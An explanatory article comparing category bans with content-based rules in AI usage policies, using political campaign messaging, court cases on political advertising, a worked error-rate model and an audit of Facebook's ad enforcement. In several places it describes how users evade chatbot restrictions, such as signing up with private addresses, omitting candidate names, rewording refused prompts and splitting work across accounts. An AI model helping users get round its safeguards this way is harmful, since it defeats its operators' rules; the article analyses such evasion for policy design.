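# Category bans and content-based rules for AI deployment

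## What is the difference between a category ban and a content-based rule?

A category ban excludes a whole class of users or a whole domain of use, whatever the individual case contains. A ban on all political campaigning is an example. A content-based rule, such as a ban on giving voters a false polling date, applies to each request or output according to its content or effect. Rules of either kind can appear in a usage policy, also called an acceptable-use policy, which is the binding list of forbidden uses set by a company that offers AI models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Anthropic with Claude. Governments can also use either kind in laws, as can platforms that carry advertising and posts in their own rules.

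A category ban and a content-based rule can lead to opposite responses to the same request. In late July and early August 2026, Washington Post reporters asked ChatGPT to write fundraising text messages aimed at mothers, on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and it wrote several. Around the start of September, they entered the same prompt and ChatGPT refused. It offered general fundraising language, but no message "specifically targeted at a demographic group such as moms". The reporters, quoted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), considered the first reply an apparent breach of OpenAI's own policy.

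Suppose a real campaign asks a chatbot to write a message that looks harmless. In it, the candidate introduces herself as a mother and a veteran, promises to work for cheaper child care and asks for ten dollars. Whether the chatbot should write it depends on whether the rule is a category ban or a content-based rule.

### Three rules for one text message

A user-class ban is a category ban that depends on who the user is. If the rule excludes candidates and their staff, the campaign can't get a text, but a supporter who types the same words at home can, and so can the Post's reporters, since a newspaper is not a campaign. The enforcer has to know who the user is, which the wording of the message doesn't reliably show. In January 2024, NPR (2024) described a pledge by OpenAI to keep official campaign workers off ChatGPT. NPR correspondent Jenna McLaughlin supposed that the company would reject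 campaign email addresses at sign-up, and she warned that proving someone used a chatbot can be difficult. Under such a check, a staffer with a private address would get through, while the campaign's treasurer would be blocked if she signed up with her work address, even if she only wanted help with a spreadsheet.

A use-domain ban depends on what the system is used for. If campaigning is the forbidden domain, the system refuses both a staffer and a supporter, even if the message is honest. Anthropic once had such a rule, and wrote in 2024 that it had "consistently prohibited" political lobbying and campaigning with its products. Enforcing this kind of ban requires knowing the purpose of the text. The purpose was clear from the Post's prompt, which mentioned a candidate and asked for money. A more careful user could request a warm note to mothers from a veteran who worries about child care,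 then add the candidate's name and the donation link by hand.

Under a content-based rule against deceiving voters, the campaign gets its text if the text is true. This rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because the enforcer can't tell from the words alone whether the candidate served in the army, whether the ten dollars will reach her, or who is really behind the message. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or political outcomes by people who hide their identity or intentions. A rival group could send the mothers' text word for word and pocket the donations.

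The two forms of rule differ in what decides a case once the facts are known. ChatGPT refused in September because the message was of a certain kind, political and aimed at a demographic group, and nobody had to find anything false in it. The rules do not differ as neatly in the evidence that enforcers look at. Enforcers often police a use-domain ban by reading prompts, and they often need to know who someone is before they can call a message deceptive.

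Anthropic's usage policies have moved from category bans towards content-based rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) sorted its rules by "who can use our products and for what purposes". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November 2026, concentrates on how people use the products and does not categorically exclude any industry or line of business. The company also gathered its rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one section, which according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) covers deceptive activity of any kind, "whether political or commercial". Such a rule would apply to a shop that fabricates customers as well as to a political campaign that fabricates voters.

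### Errors, and three tests for a rule

Enforcers of either kind of rule make mistakes. A false positive is a permitted case that they wrongly block, and a false negative is a forbidden case that they wrongly allow. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test for both. The company gave its models 300 harmful election prompts, such as attempts to produce election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. It then counted how often each model refused the harmful prompts and helped with the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or with about one error in 600 prompts. The combined figure doesn't show whether that error was a false positive or a false negative.

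The legitimate half of the test included requests to create campaign content. At a company with a use-domain ban on campaigning, testers would have marked helpful answers to those requests as false negatives. An error rate therefore measures how well a company applies its rule, not whether it has the right one. Three other tests are more useful for judging that.

The first is evasion, getting a forbidden use through by hiding the category, changing the wording or moving to another tool. The staffer's use of a private email address hides the category, and leaving the candidate's name out of the note to mothers changes the wording. Campaigns can also evade a ban by handing the work to someone else. Political consultants told the Post that they expect campaigns to outsource more AI-generated material to super PACs, outside groups that can spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate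 that spending with a candidate. A ban that named only candidates and their staff would not apply to those groups.

A rule is overbroad when it targets harmful use but also blocks harmless use. Unlike a false positive, overbreadth can occur even when enforcement is perfect. A perfectly enforced ban on campaigning still stops the honest text to mothers. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) reports complaints from users that the company's blanket approach to political content had also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. Content-based rules can be overbroad too. For example, a ban on exaggeration in political messages would block most campaign writing.

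Verifiability is how well the enforcer and outsiders can establish that a rule applies and has been kept. When a rule covers a class of users, public records help show whether it applies. The Post used campaign finance disclosures to count 39 congressional candidates who had paid for an OpenAI subscription. But the payments do not show what the campaigns typed, and only two candidates wrote in their filings that they had used the subscription for advertising. Outsiders can also test a chatbot with their own prompts, as the Post did, but a single test proves little. When the reporters asked ChatGPT for an email soliciting donations to a particular candidate, it sometimes complied, then refused the same prompt later that day.

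### Where a rule can take hold

Someone can apply a rule to the mothers' text at several points between the campaign's first contact with the AI company and the text's arrival on a voter's phone. Different facts are available at each point.

The simplest way for a company to check who a user is at sign-up is self-declaration, in which the company relies on users to say whether they fall in the restricted category. The company can also require proof. Under verified access, users who prove their identity or profession get uses that the company refuses to others. OpenAI runs a programme of this kind for cyber defence and, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), has offered access to the makers of registered voting systems in the United States.

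Signing up also creates a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) incorporate the usage policy, which also binds developers who build on Claude and the people who use their products. The contract does not block messages by itself, but it gives the company grounds to act when it learns of a breach. Anthropic's listed responses range from a warning to throttling, suspension, and account termination. Sometimes the evidence comes from the customer. Semafor reported in 2023 that OpenAI stepped in after FiscalNote, a Washington company, announced in a press release that it would use ChatGPT in the lobbying and advocacy industry. The lines about that use disappeared from the release, and an editor's note narrowed the use to "grassroots advocacy campaigns".

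Training happens before any of this, but it takes effect only when someone makes a request. Developers reward a model for the responses they want until it tends to produce them without being told to. Anthropic does this to make Claude even-handed about politics, and it repeats the instruction in the system prompt, a text it places before every conversation on Claude.ai. Training suits rules about content or domain but works poorly for rules about users, because the model usually has only the conversation to go on, and anyone can claim to be a civics teacher.

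The company can then filter requests and outputs, usually with a classifier, a model that scores a request, output or ad for how likely it is to break a rule. The company chooses the score at which it acts. A lower threshold lets fewer forbidden cases through but blocks more permitted ones. The company can also change an output instead of blocking it. When users ask for images that depict election interference or might discourage voting, OpenAI now has its system draw them as cartoons, so that viewers are less likely to mistake them for photographs.

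Account review can consider more than one exchange. In the Russian case, OpenAI's investigators started from some AI-generated social media posts and found a website with copied academic work, an index of national "sovereignty" that was flattering to Russia, and a supposedly Israel-based institute whose operators had disguised their Russian origins. The investigators then banned the accounts. A filter that scored each post separately would not have had access to this evidence.

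Once the text leaves the chatbot, the AI company has little control over it, and control passes to the distributor. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Ads Disallows Impersonate Public Figures With AI* that Google's advertising rules forbid using AI to impersonate public figures, even when the advertiser discloses it. A distributor may not know how a customer made the material. OpenAI therefore attaches a watermark and metadata to the images its tools generate, and suggests that social media companies use them when deciding which civic content to recommend. These marks don't help with a plain text message to mothers.

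The AI company controls every point up to account review, and the platform controls distribution. A state can put duties on either of them, or on the campaign itself. American states have mostly regulated the campaign. More than 30 have rules on AI in campaign ads, and most of those require disclosure, according to OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster. North Dakota and California also require campaigns that text voters through a virtual assistant to disclose this in the first message, according to OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026). A state cannot see the prompts and may rely on complaints. Oregon's law took effect before the 2024 election but was not tested until 2026, when a congressional candidate asked for an investigation into another politician's videos.

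### Rules between the poles

Many working rules mix the two forms. OpenAI forbids "scaled campaign messaging", which its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* describe as generating or distributing material at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Like a category ban, the rule covers a domain, but it applies to all users, not only campaigns, and what it forbids within that domain depends on conduct and scale. A candidate may get help with a speech she will deliver to a room full of mothers, but not with the same appeal as a text message for distribution to mothers, even if a staff member reviews it before it is sent.

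The enforcer of such a rule also needs to know how many people will receive the message, which a single request seldom reveals. The same text could go to a cousin or to a hundred thousand voters. OpenAI has drawn roughly this line for some time. *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on the company's forum, quotes Kim Malfacini of OpenAI's trust and safety team telling the New York Times that campaigns could use the tools for campaigning and that "the scaled use" was the target. Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, complained to the Post that a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting that policy.

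Other policies also mix the two approaches. Google's rule on impersonation is content-based because someone must examine the ad, but disclosing the use of AI does not exempt the ad, and in that respect the rule is as blunt as a category ban. Anthropic treats some legal, financial and employment uses as high-risk, but it imposes conditions on that category, such as human oversight and disclosure, instead of refusing those uses.

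### "Content-based" in American constitutional law

American lawyers use "content-based" in a wider sense that covers much of what a category ban does. The standard statement of that sense is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). A small church that met in borrowed buildings had sued Gilbert, a town in Arizona, which had different rules for different kinds of outdoor sign. An "ideological" sign could be up to 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely. A "political" sign, one designed to influence an election, could be larger but had to come down after the vote. A sign directing people to an event such as a church service could be no larger than six square feet and go up no more than 12 hours beforehand.

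The appeals court sided with the town. According to FIRE, a free-speech organisation, the court reasoned that "category-based" restrictions were not content-based if they showed no animus towards a viewpoint. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that a law is content-based if it applies to speech "because of the topic discussed or the idea or message expressed". For example, a law that banned sound trucks only for political speech would be content-based even if it restricted every political party equally. A law that singles out speakers instead of subjects is treated the same way if the legislature's preference among speakers reflects a preference about content.

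In that vocabulary, a statute forbidding chatbots to write campaign material would be content-based, although in AI policy terms it is a use-domain ban. A statute against deceptive campaign texts would be content-based in both senses. Courts presume that content-based laws are unconstitutional and uphold them only under strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Justice Breyer, who agreed with the result, thought this approach too mechanical and would have treated content discrimination as a rule of thumb in many contexts.

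The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so OpenAI can refuse the mothers' text because of its subject. If a state legislature ordered the same refusal, the state would have to defend the order under strict scrutiny. Opponents have already challenged some of the state laws on campaign deepfakes as unconstitutional.

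## What are the general arguments for each kind of rule?

Most arguments about category bans come from older disputes over dogs in restaurants, speed limits, television advertisements and T-shirts, and they apply to chatbots with few changes. A company that bans campaigning has the same problem as a restaurant owner who bans dogs. The harm is hard to recognise in advance, and the feature that is easy to recognise is only loosely connected to the harm.

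### Rules built on proxies

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer describes a restaurant owner who bans dogs after one runs around and bothers the guests. The owner wants to prevent annoyance, and bans dogs because they often annoy people and anyone at the door can recognise one. The ban is overinclusive because it keeps out even a sleeping dog that would have bothered nobody, and underinclusive because it does nothing about a shouting guest.

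The owner can rewrite the "no dogs" sign to exempt guide dogs, then small dogs, then quiet dogs. Each exception makes the rule fit its purpose better, but also brings it closer to "no annoying guests", which requires someone at the door to judge who is annoying.

A ban on campaigning is also both too broad and too narrow if its purpose is to prevent deception. It covers the honest fundraising text to mothers but not a prankster with no link to any campaign who sends out a false polling date. Advertising bans have a similar gap, according to Dobber, Ó Fathaigh and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe*. An advertiser can avoid promoting any party or candidate and still choose a subject and message that favour one of them.

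According to Schauer, people follow a rule, unlike a rule of thumb, even when they can see that the generalisation behind it fails. A doorman who admits every quiet dog despite a "no dogs" sign is applying the owner's purpose and treating the sign as advice. Similarly, a company that allowed every harmless campaign request would no longer have a ban on campaigning.

Schauer accepted this drawback because he distrusted the people who apply rules. A wise doorman would do better without the sign, but a biased or hurried one might do much worse, and the owner may not know who will be on duty. A rule also lets guests plan ahead and keeps the decision with the owner. At an AI company, the doorman is usually a model and sometimes a human reviewer. The argument from distrust weakens as the model's judgment improves, but the model must be accurate on more than ordinary requests, because users can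 argue with a chatbot, lie to it and try again with a new story.

Content-based rules use proxies too. A rule against giving a false polling date would block a novelist whose character spreads one, and it would miss a message that gives the right date but falsely threatens that police will arrest voters. A classifier adds another proxy, since its score only estimates whether the text breaks the rule. A false date is still much closer to the harm than the sender's working for a campaign, but applying the rule requires knowing the right date.

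### When to decide what a rule means

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, treated the cost of fit as an economic question. He distinguished rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards, as with a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed.

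Rules usually take more work to create than standards. To choose a speed limit of 55, officials have to study roads and accidents first. With a standard they can skip that work, but drivers have to guess what a court will call excessive, and the court has to decide when a case arrives. The choice depends largely on how often similar cases recur. Suppose a company needs 1,000 hours to write detailed guidance on fundraising messages, and the guidance cuts the time for each decision from eleven minutes to one. The company recovers the time it spent after 6,000 decisions. For a type of request that turns up twice a year, it would do better to judge each one as it arrives.

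If guidance takes effort *F* to write and saves effort *s* on each decision, writing it saves effort overall once the number of decisions exceeds *F*/*s*. A chatbot with many millions of users quickly passes that number for common requests, which is a reason to decide in advance how to handle those requests.

Kaplow's argument supports precise rules for frequent cases, but it is less clearly a reason to ban a category, because a precise rule can be either a category ban or a content-based rule. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) distinguishes when a command gets its content from how detailed it is. People who complain that rules are overinclusive often compare a simple rule with a complex standard, although lawmakers can write a complex rule if they are willing to do the extra work. "No service to registered candidates" is a category ban that a company can settle in advance.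 "No political content" is also a category ban, but it leaves most decisions about what counts as political for later. Content-based rules vary in the same way. "No false polling dates" is nearly complete when the company publishes it, whereas "no deception" still needs to be interpreted case by case.

Kaplow also considered the burden on the people who have to obey. They are more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out what it means for them. Developers fix a classifier's behaviour in advance, and each decision costs them very little, but users can't read its threshold the way they read a speed limit. A campaign manager can understand a ban on campaigning in a minute, but she can't easily predict what a chatbot will do if it writes an email for her in the morning and refuses the same prompt in the afternoon.

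### Two animal-rights films

In January 1994 VgT, a Swiss animal-protection association, tried to buy television time for a film responding to the meat industry's commercials. The film showed a sow building a shelter for her piglets in a forest, then pigs gnawing at the bars of small pens, and urged viewers to eat less meat. The company that sold advertising on Swiss national television refused it because of its "clear political character". Swiss law banned political advertising on radio and television but allowed the meat industry's commercials because they counted as ordinary trade.

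In *VgT Verein gegen Tierfabriken v. Switzerland* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state might want to stop wealthy groups from buying political advantage, but nobody had argued that VgT was such a group. The Swiss authorities had explained why the country had a ban, but not why those reasons justified silencing this association. The judges unanimously found a violation of freedom of expression (European Audiovisual Observatory, *Case of VGT Verein gegen Tierfabriken v. Switzerland*).

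The same reasoning helped a small Norwegian pensioners' party in *TV Vest v. Norway* (2008). Dobber and colleagues recount that television election coverage had hardly mentioned the party, which was not one of the rich parties that Norway's ban was meant to restrain. This kind of review makes any proxy for harm hard to defend, because a state that must show the harm in every case loses much of the benefit of a general ban.

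Animal Defenders International, a British group, brought a very similar case and lost. In 2005 it wanted to broadcast a 20-second film showing a girl in chains in an animal's cage, and later a chimpanzee in her place. British law banned advertisements from groups whose aims were wholly or mainly political (a user-class ban) and advertisements directed to a political end (a use-domain ban). The body that cleared advertisements for broadcast refused the film because of the group's aims. Lord Scott, one of the House of Lords judges in the case, called the width of the law "remarkable", since it could stop such a group from running even advertisements with no political content.

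In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights voted nine to eight to uphold the UK's ban on political advertising on television and radio. The majority held that a state may adopt general measures for situations defined in advance, even if they lead to bad results in some individual cases. They also held that the stronger the general reasons for a measure, the less its effect on one applicant matters. They asked only whether Parliament's choice fell within the discretion that the Convention leaves to states, not whether Parliament could have chosen a milder rule. Ó Fathaigh (2013), in *Case Law Strasbourg Animal Defenders v UK*, described this approach as a new method for reviewing blanket bans, and Lewis, another legal scholar, also thought the judges had departed from their recent case law.

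The majority was partly concerned about evasion. Animal Defenders had proposed letting campaign groups advertise outside election periods. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that wealthy interests would set up such groups as fronts, and would create many of them to get round a spending cap. The Independent Television Commission, then the regulator of commercial television, had warned in 2002 that a ban on named parties would do little because front organisations are easy to create. On this view, a wide ban is harder to evade than a narrow one. But a wide ban also restricts more people and groups that were not evading anything, including Animal Defenders.

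The majority also worried about arbitrariness. If officials had to distinguish between advertisers and advertisements case by case, the result could be uncertainty, litigation, delay and accusations of discrimination. Judge Bratza, who voted with the majority, wrote that the law was meant to avoid individual judgments about a group's wealth or the worthiness of its cause. He added that animal protection might be fairly uncontroversial, but abortion and immigration were not.

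Five of the eight dissenters pointed out that the Court was now treating practically the same ban as unnecessary in Switzerland but necessary in Britain. The law was supposed to protect small groups from being outspent, they wrote, yet it kept those groups out altogether. They compared this to a decision to "lock the gates to the cricket field" in order to level the pitch. They suggested reviewing each proposed advertisement instead, as already happened with commercial ones. Judge Tulkens, joined by two colleagues, objected that British authorities had dismissed milder rules as "difficult" in general terms, without any expert report on whether other solutions would work.

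The dissenters had the stronger argument on the evidence. Many European states ran narrower systems, and a survey by European broadcasting regulators had found that the few countries without any restrictions on paid political advertising reported no particular problem. But the individual review they proposed would have been difficult. Nobody claimed that the film about primates was false, and to decide whether it distorted public debate, a reviewer would have needed to know how much money its backers had and how much the other side could afford to spend. Arbitrariness is a serious objection to a rule that requires such judgments, but a weaker one to a rule against false polling dates, because a reviewer can look up the correct date.

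An AI company can use the majority's arguments about fronts and arbitrary enforcement, but it can't claim the deference the majority showed Parliament. The majority gave considerable weight to the process behind the ban, in which several expert bodies examined it, the government considered alternatives, and the law passed without a dissenting vote. A company that adds a rule to its usage policy has not gone through a comparable process. The British ban also left Animal Defenders free to show its film on the internet and in other media. Dobber and colleagues thought it unclear whether the judges would extend the ruling even to a law against online political micro-targeting, in which advertisers use personal data to tailor messages to small groups.

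### The word "political"

A category ban avoids case-by-case judgment only if people can tell what belongs to the category. Minnesota's ban on political clothing at polling places failed because they could not. State law forbade people to wear political badges, buttons or "other political insignia" inside a polling place on election day. Election judges, the officials who run Minnesota's polling places, decided what counted. In 2010 a voter, Andrew Cilek, said that officials had turned him away. He was wearing a button that read "Please I. D. Me" and a T-shirt with the slogan "Don't Tread on Me" and the logo of the Tea Party Patriots, a conservative group.

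In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed Minnesota's ban on political apparel at polling places. Restrictions on subject matter usually face strict scrutiny, but because a polling place is government property set aside for voting, the ban only had to be reasonable and not target a viewpoint. Seven justices agreed that the state could try to keep campaigning away from people as they voted, but they struck down the ban because the state had no sensible way to separate what it allowed from what it forbade.

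Minnesota's guidance prohibited items with the name of a party or candidate and items for or against a ballot question. The Court found these categories clear, but the guidance also forbade "issue oriented material designed to influence or impact voting". Minnesota's lawyers explained that an issue was anything on which a candidate or party had taken a stance, so an election judge would have had to remember the positions of everyone on the ballot. Chief Justice Roberts asked whether the state would forbid a "Support Our Troops" shirt if a candidate had spoken about military funding, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky*.

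The last item in the guidance was material that promoted a group with "recognizable political views". Minnesota said it meant only well-known views, so whether the rule applied depended on what a particular election judge knew. The state's own answers were odd, since it would have allowed a shirt with the text of the First Amendment but not one with the text of the Second, on the right to bear arms, according to *Supreme Court Decides Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky*, by the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels.

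The ruling therefore does not defend content-based rules in general. SCOTUSblog's *Court strikes down Minnesota ban on “political” apparel at the polls* reports that the justices pointed to clearer laws in other states without endorsing them. California, for instance, bars apparel that advocates for or against candidates or measures on the ballot. Morrison (2018), in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky*, complained that the ground for the decision was so narrow that Minnesota could restore nearly the same restrictions with better drafting. In a footnote, the Court also appeared to accept that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote. Justice Sotomayor, who dissented with Justice Breyer, would first have asked Minnesota's highest court what the statute meant.

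A usage policy that forbids "political content" without defining it repeats Minnesota's mistake. Someone has to decide whether a request for a poem about veterans is political, and a model may classify the same request differently depending on how the prompt is worded. The company could limit the ban to messages that name a candidate or a ballot measure. Reviewers would then agree more often, and users would know what was banned. But an advertiser could evade such a ban by leaving out the name, and Britain made its ban broad to prevent that kind of evasion.

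### A worked example

Invented numbers make some of these trade-offs easier to compare. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 20,000 come from political campaigns. Suppose also that 1,000 requests are deceptive, and 600 of those come from campaigns. Campaigns then send 2% of all requests and 60% of the deceptive ones, so "campaign" looks like a very good proxy for deception, even though 19,400 of the 20,000 campaign requests are honest.

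The company first tries a user-class ban on campaigns. Half the deceptive campaigners hide who they are, and so do a tenth of the honest ones. The ban stops 300 deceptive requests and 17,460 honest ones. It misses 700 deceptive requests, 300 from campaigners who hid and 400 from people outside the banned class.

Alternatively, the company could run a filter on every request. If the filter catches 80% of the deceptive requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it stops 800 deceptive requests and 9,990 honest ones. The company could also combine the two ideas by running the filter only on requests it can identify as coming from campaigns. This would stop 240 deceptive requests and about 175 honest ones.

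| Rule | Deceptive requests stopped | Honest requests blocked | Deceptive requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on campaigns | 300 | 17,460 | 700 |
| Filter on all requests | 800 | 9,990 | 200 |
| Filter on identified campaigns | 240 | about 175 | 760 |

The honest requests in the first row are examples of overbreadth and those in the other two rows are false positives, but the difference hardly matters to the people who made them.

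For the general formulas, let *N* be the number of requests and *D* the number of deceptive ones. Campaigns make *C* requests, of which *K* are deceptive. A share *e* of the deceptive campaigners and a share *g* of the honest ones hide their category. The filter catches a share *t* of deceptive requests and wrongly blocks a share *f* of honest ones. Then:

- The ban stops *K*(1 − *e*) deceptive requests and (*C* − *K*)(1 − *g*) honest ones.
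- The filter on all requests stops *tD* deceptive requests and *f*(*N* − *D*) honest ones.
- The narrow filter stops *tK*(1 − *e*) deceptive requests and *f*(*C* − *K*)(1 − *g*) honest ones.

The ban and the full filter block equally many honest requests when *f* = (*C* − *K*)(1 − *g*)/(*N* − *D*). With the numbers above, that is 17,460 divided by 999,000, or about 1.75%. They stop equally many deceptive requests when *t* = *K*(1 − *e*)/*D*, which is 30%. In effect, the ban is a crude filter with a catch rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of about 1.75%, so any filter with a higher catch rate and a lower false-positive rate is better than the ban.

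Small changes in the false-positive rate matter a great deal because honest requests outnumber deceptive ones by 999 to 1. At 3%, compared with the 1.75% it has to beat, the full filter would block 29,970 honest requests, far more than the ban. Published error rates can mislead for the same reason. Half the prompts in Anthropic's election test were harmful, so a model's overall score on it is a poor guide to how many honest users the model would turn away in a population like this one.

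The ranking also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the company considers one missed deceptive request as bad as *w* blocked honest requests. The total harm from a rule is then *w* times the number of deceptive requests it misses, plus the number of honest requests it blocks.

At the original error rates, the ban is worse than the full filter whatever the value of *w*, because it misses more deceptive requests and blocks more honest ones. That leaves a choice between the two filters. Extending the filter from identified campaigns to everyone stops 560 more deceptive requests and blocks about 9,815 more honest ones, or about 17.5 honest requests for each additional deceptive one stopped. The full filter is therefore better than the narrow one only if *w* is above 17.5. A company might well put *w* in the hundreds for a false polling date that could reach thousands of voters,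 while it might choose five for an exaggerated fundraising appeal.

The ban does better if the filter is weak. Suppose deceptive users learn to reword their requests and the filter's catch rate falls to 20%. The filter now stops only 200 deceptive requests and still blocks 9,990 honest ones. The ban stops 100 more deceptive requests but also blocks 7,470 more honest ones. The ban then ranks best of the three rules if *w* is above about 75.

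A company can also keep the full filter and add the ban. With the original catch rate of 80%, the ban adds little, because the filter already catches most of what the ban would stop. The ban stops 60 more deceptive requests and blocks about 17,285 more honest ones, or about 288 honest requests for each deceptive one. With a catch rate of 20%, that ratio falls to 72. So a category ban is most useful where nobody can reliably recognise the harmful content.

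### What the numbers leave out

The model counts only the requests people make, so it leaves out those that a rule deters. A campaign with a lawyer and a reputation to protect may read the ban and never ask, while a fraudster ignores it. If so, the figure of 17,460 understates how much honest use the ban prevents. Deterrence can also help the company, since a deceptive user who loses an account may find it hard to start again.

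A filter without such a penalty is weaker than its catch rate suggests. If each reworded attempt had an independent 20% chance of getting through, a user who tried five times would have about a 67% chance of succeeding. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can watch for repeated failures. But the example assumes that a fixed share of users evade the ban, and it includes no separate evasion rate for the filter. Neither assumption would hold for long as users learned how to evade the rules.

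Review costs money as well. If every blocked user appealed, the company would have 17,760 cases under the ban, 10,790 under the full filter and about 415 under the narrow one. A reviewer enforcing the ban only has to establish whether the user works for a campaign. Deciding whether a message is deceptive, as the filter requires, is harder and may mean checking a claim about a candidate's military record. If the first task took two minutes and the second fifteen, the ban would need 592 hours of review and the full filter about 2,700, even though the filter blocks fewer people. Kaplow's comparison applies here too, and the cost of review can reverse the ranking for a company with few reviewers.

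The model's largest omission is harm from volume. In the model, an honest request is harmless, so every honest request the ban blocks counts against the ban. But voters might be worse off if they receive forty truthful fundraising texts a day, and a perfect filter for deception would let all of them through. The British ban on broadcast political advertising rested partly on this kind of worry. In the House of Lords, Lord Bingham feared that the public might come to accept political aims "by dint of constant repetition" rather than because debate had shown them to be right.

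If the harm comes from the volume of messages, blocking some of the 17,460 requests was a benefit of the ban rather than a drawback. A cap on the number of messages would be a narrower remedy, and OpenAI's rule against scaled campaign messaging comes close to one. Enforcing a cap requires counting messages, which is easier than judging whether they are true. But a campaign could evade it by splitting its messages among a hundred chatbot accounts, much as the British government expected wealthy interests to get round spending limits by dividing their money among allied groups.

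## How well did platforms enforce political-ad rules before 2025?

Twitter banned political advertising in 2019. Facebook allowed political ads as long as advertisers declared them, except for a few months around the 2020 US election, when it banned them too. Both companies had to pick political ads out of a much larger number of ordinary ones. Researchers later measured how often Facebook got this wrong, and these real error rates can be compared with the invented ones in the worked example.

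### Twitter's ban

Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, announced the platform's ban on political ads at the end of October 2019, and it took effect on 22 November. According to AdExchanger's *Twitter Unveils Its Political Ad Ban Policy*, Twitter counted an ad as political if it referred to a candidate, a party, an official, a referendum, a ballot measure, a law, a regulation or a court outcome. This use-domain ban also covered appeals for votes and for money. The policy barred candidates, parties, officials and super PACs, among others, from running any ad with political content. News publishers could still promote their reporting, but not opinion pieces or endorsements.

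Ads for causes were harder to place. Twitter required advertisers to get certified before they could run ads that, for example, raised awareness about the environment or called for action on social equity. Certified advertisers could choose their audience only by broad region, keyword or interest, and couldn't use keywords such as "liberal" or "conservative". An environmental group could ask people to care about clean air but couldn't name the clean-air bill before the legislature. A charity could apparently run an ad sceptical of climate change if the ad didn't tell people to take specific action.

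Del Harvey, Twitter's head of trust and safety, told reporters that "some areas" of the company's political-ad rules would be "more subjective" and that Twitter would certainly make mistakes. She planned to combine automated checks with human review and to rely on users to report ads that got through.

Twitter's ban ended because Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. The company relaxed its limits on cause ads in the United States in January 2023 and, after being renamed X, began accepting American campaign ads again that August. Facebook provides better evidence on enforcement because its public ad archive let outsiders count the mistakes.

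### How Facebook sorted its ads

Facebook ordinarily relied on advertisers to declare which of their ads were political. Those who declared an ad political had to confirm their identity and location and name whoever had paid for it. Political ads included any ad by, for or about a candidate, party or political figure, any ad about an election, and any ad on a "social issue" that sought to influence public opinion.

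If an advertiser did not declare an ad as political, Facebook checked the ad before it ran, mostly with software. An ad that failed this check never ran. Facebook could still remove an ad that passed if the software or a user flagged it later, and it then archived the ad with a note that the ad had run without a disclaimer.

Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, measured how well Facebook caught undeclared political ads once they were running. The ad archive's data feed listed only ads already marked as political, so the researchers wrote software to visit Facebook's public ad portal about once a day from July 2020 to February 2021. It recorded the ads running on the pages of 215,030 advertisers who had each run at least one ad marked as political. The software checked whether Facebook had acted on each ad 14 days after first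 recording it. The final dataset contained 4.2 million political ads, about 98% of them declared by the advertiser, and 29.6 million other ads.

### Counting the mistakes

To find false positives, three of the authors read a random sample of 300 ads that Facebook had taken down as political and 300 that advertisers had declared as political. All 600 came from American advertisers, so that the readers could understand the text and its context. They judged each ad by Facebook's definition instead of their own idea of politics, then met to correct simple mistakes. They recorded a disagreement when they still differed over what the definition meant.

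The researchers judged that 166 of the 300 ads Facebook took down, or 55%, were not political, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. They agreed that 65 were political, so only 22% of the takedowns were clearly right. They could not agree on the other 69, but counted them all as correct when calculating Facebook's accuracy.

Nearly half of the wrong takedowns, 73 of the 166, were for commercial products or services. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* include a Ford dealer in Las Vegas advertising new models and a local news app reporting a county's COVID-19 cases. The readers attributed only six errors to a misleading word, such as the name of a shop called "Mayors". The disputed ads included house listings in which a candidate's yard sign happened to be visible. Three researchers with time to discuss the ads could not settle 23% of the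 cases, whereas Minnesota's election judges had to make similar decisions at the door of a polling place.

The researchers could find false negatives without judging an ad's content, because Facebook required political actors to declare all their ads. If a senator's page ran an undeclared ad and Facebook left it up, that counted as a false negative. The researchers therefore needed a reliable list of political actors, which they built from American campaign-finance records, Brazil's register of candidates, hand-made lists of political pages and the categories that page owners had chosen, such as "Politician". One researcher checked by hand the pages from the American records that had undetected ads, and a random sample of 50 American pages whose owners had chosen a political category.

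The 102,617 pages on the list failed to declare 122,973 ads. Facebook caught 6,010 of these (4.9%) and missed 116,963, which is 61% more than the total number of ads it took down in the same way from all types of advertisers.

| Undeclared ads | Facebook took the ad down | Facebook left it up |
|---|---|---|
| Political | about 32,500 | at least 116,963 |
| Not political | about 40,200 | about 29.5 million |

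The left-hand column applies the American error rate to takedowns worldwide. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*, by the same researchers, adds up the three smaller cells and concludes that Facebook made the wrong decision on 83% of the ads that either it or the researchers considered political.

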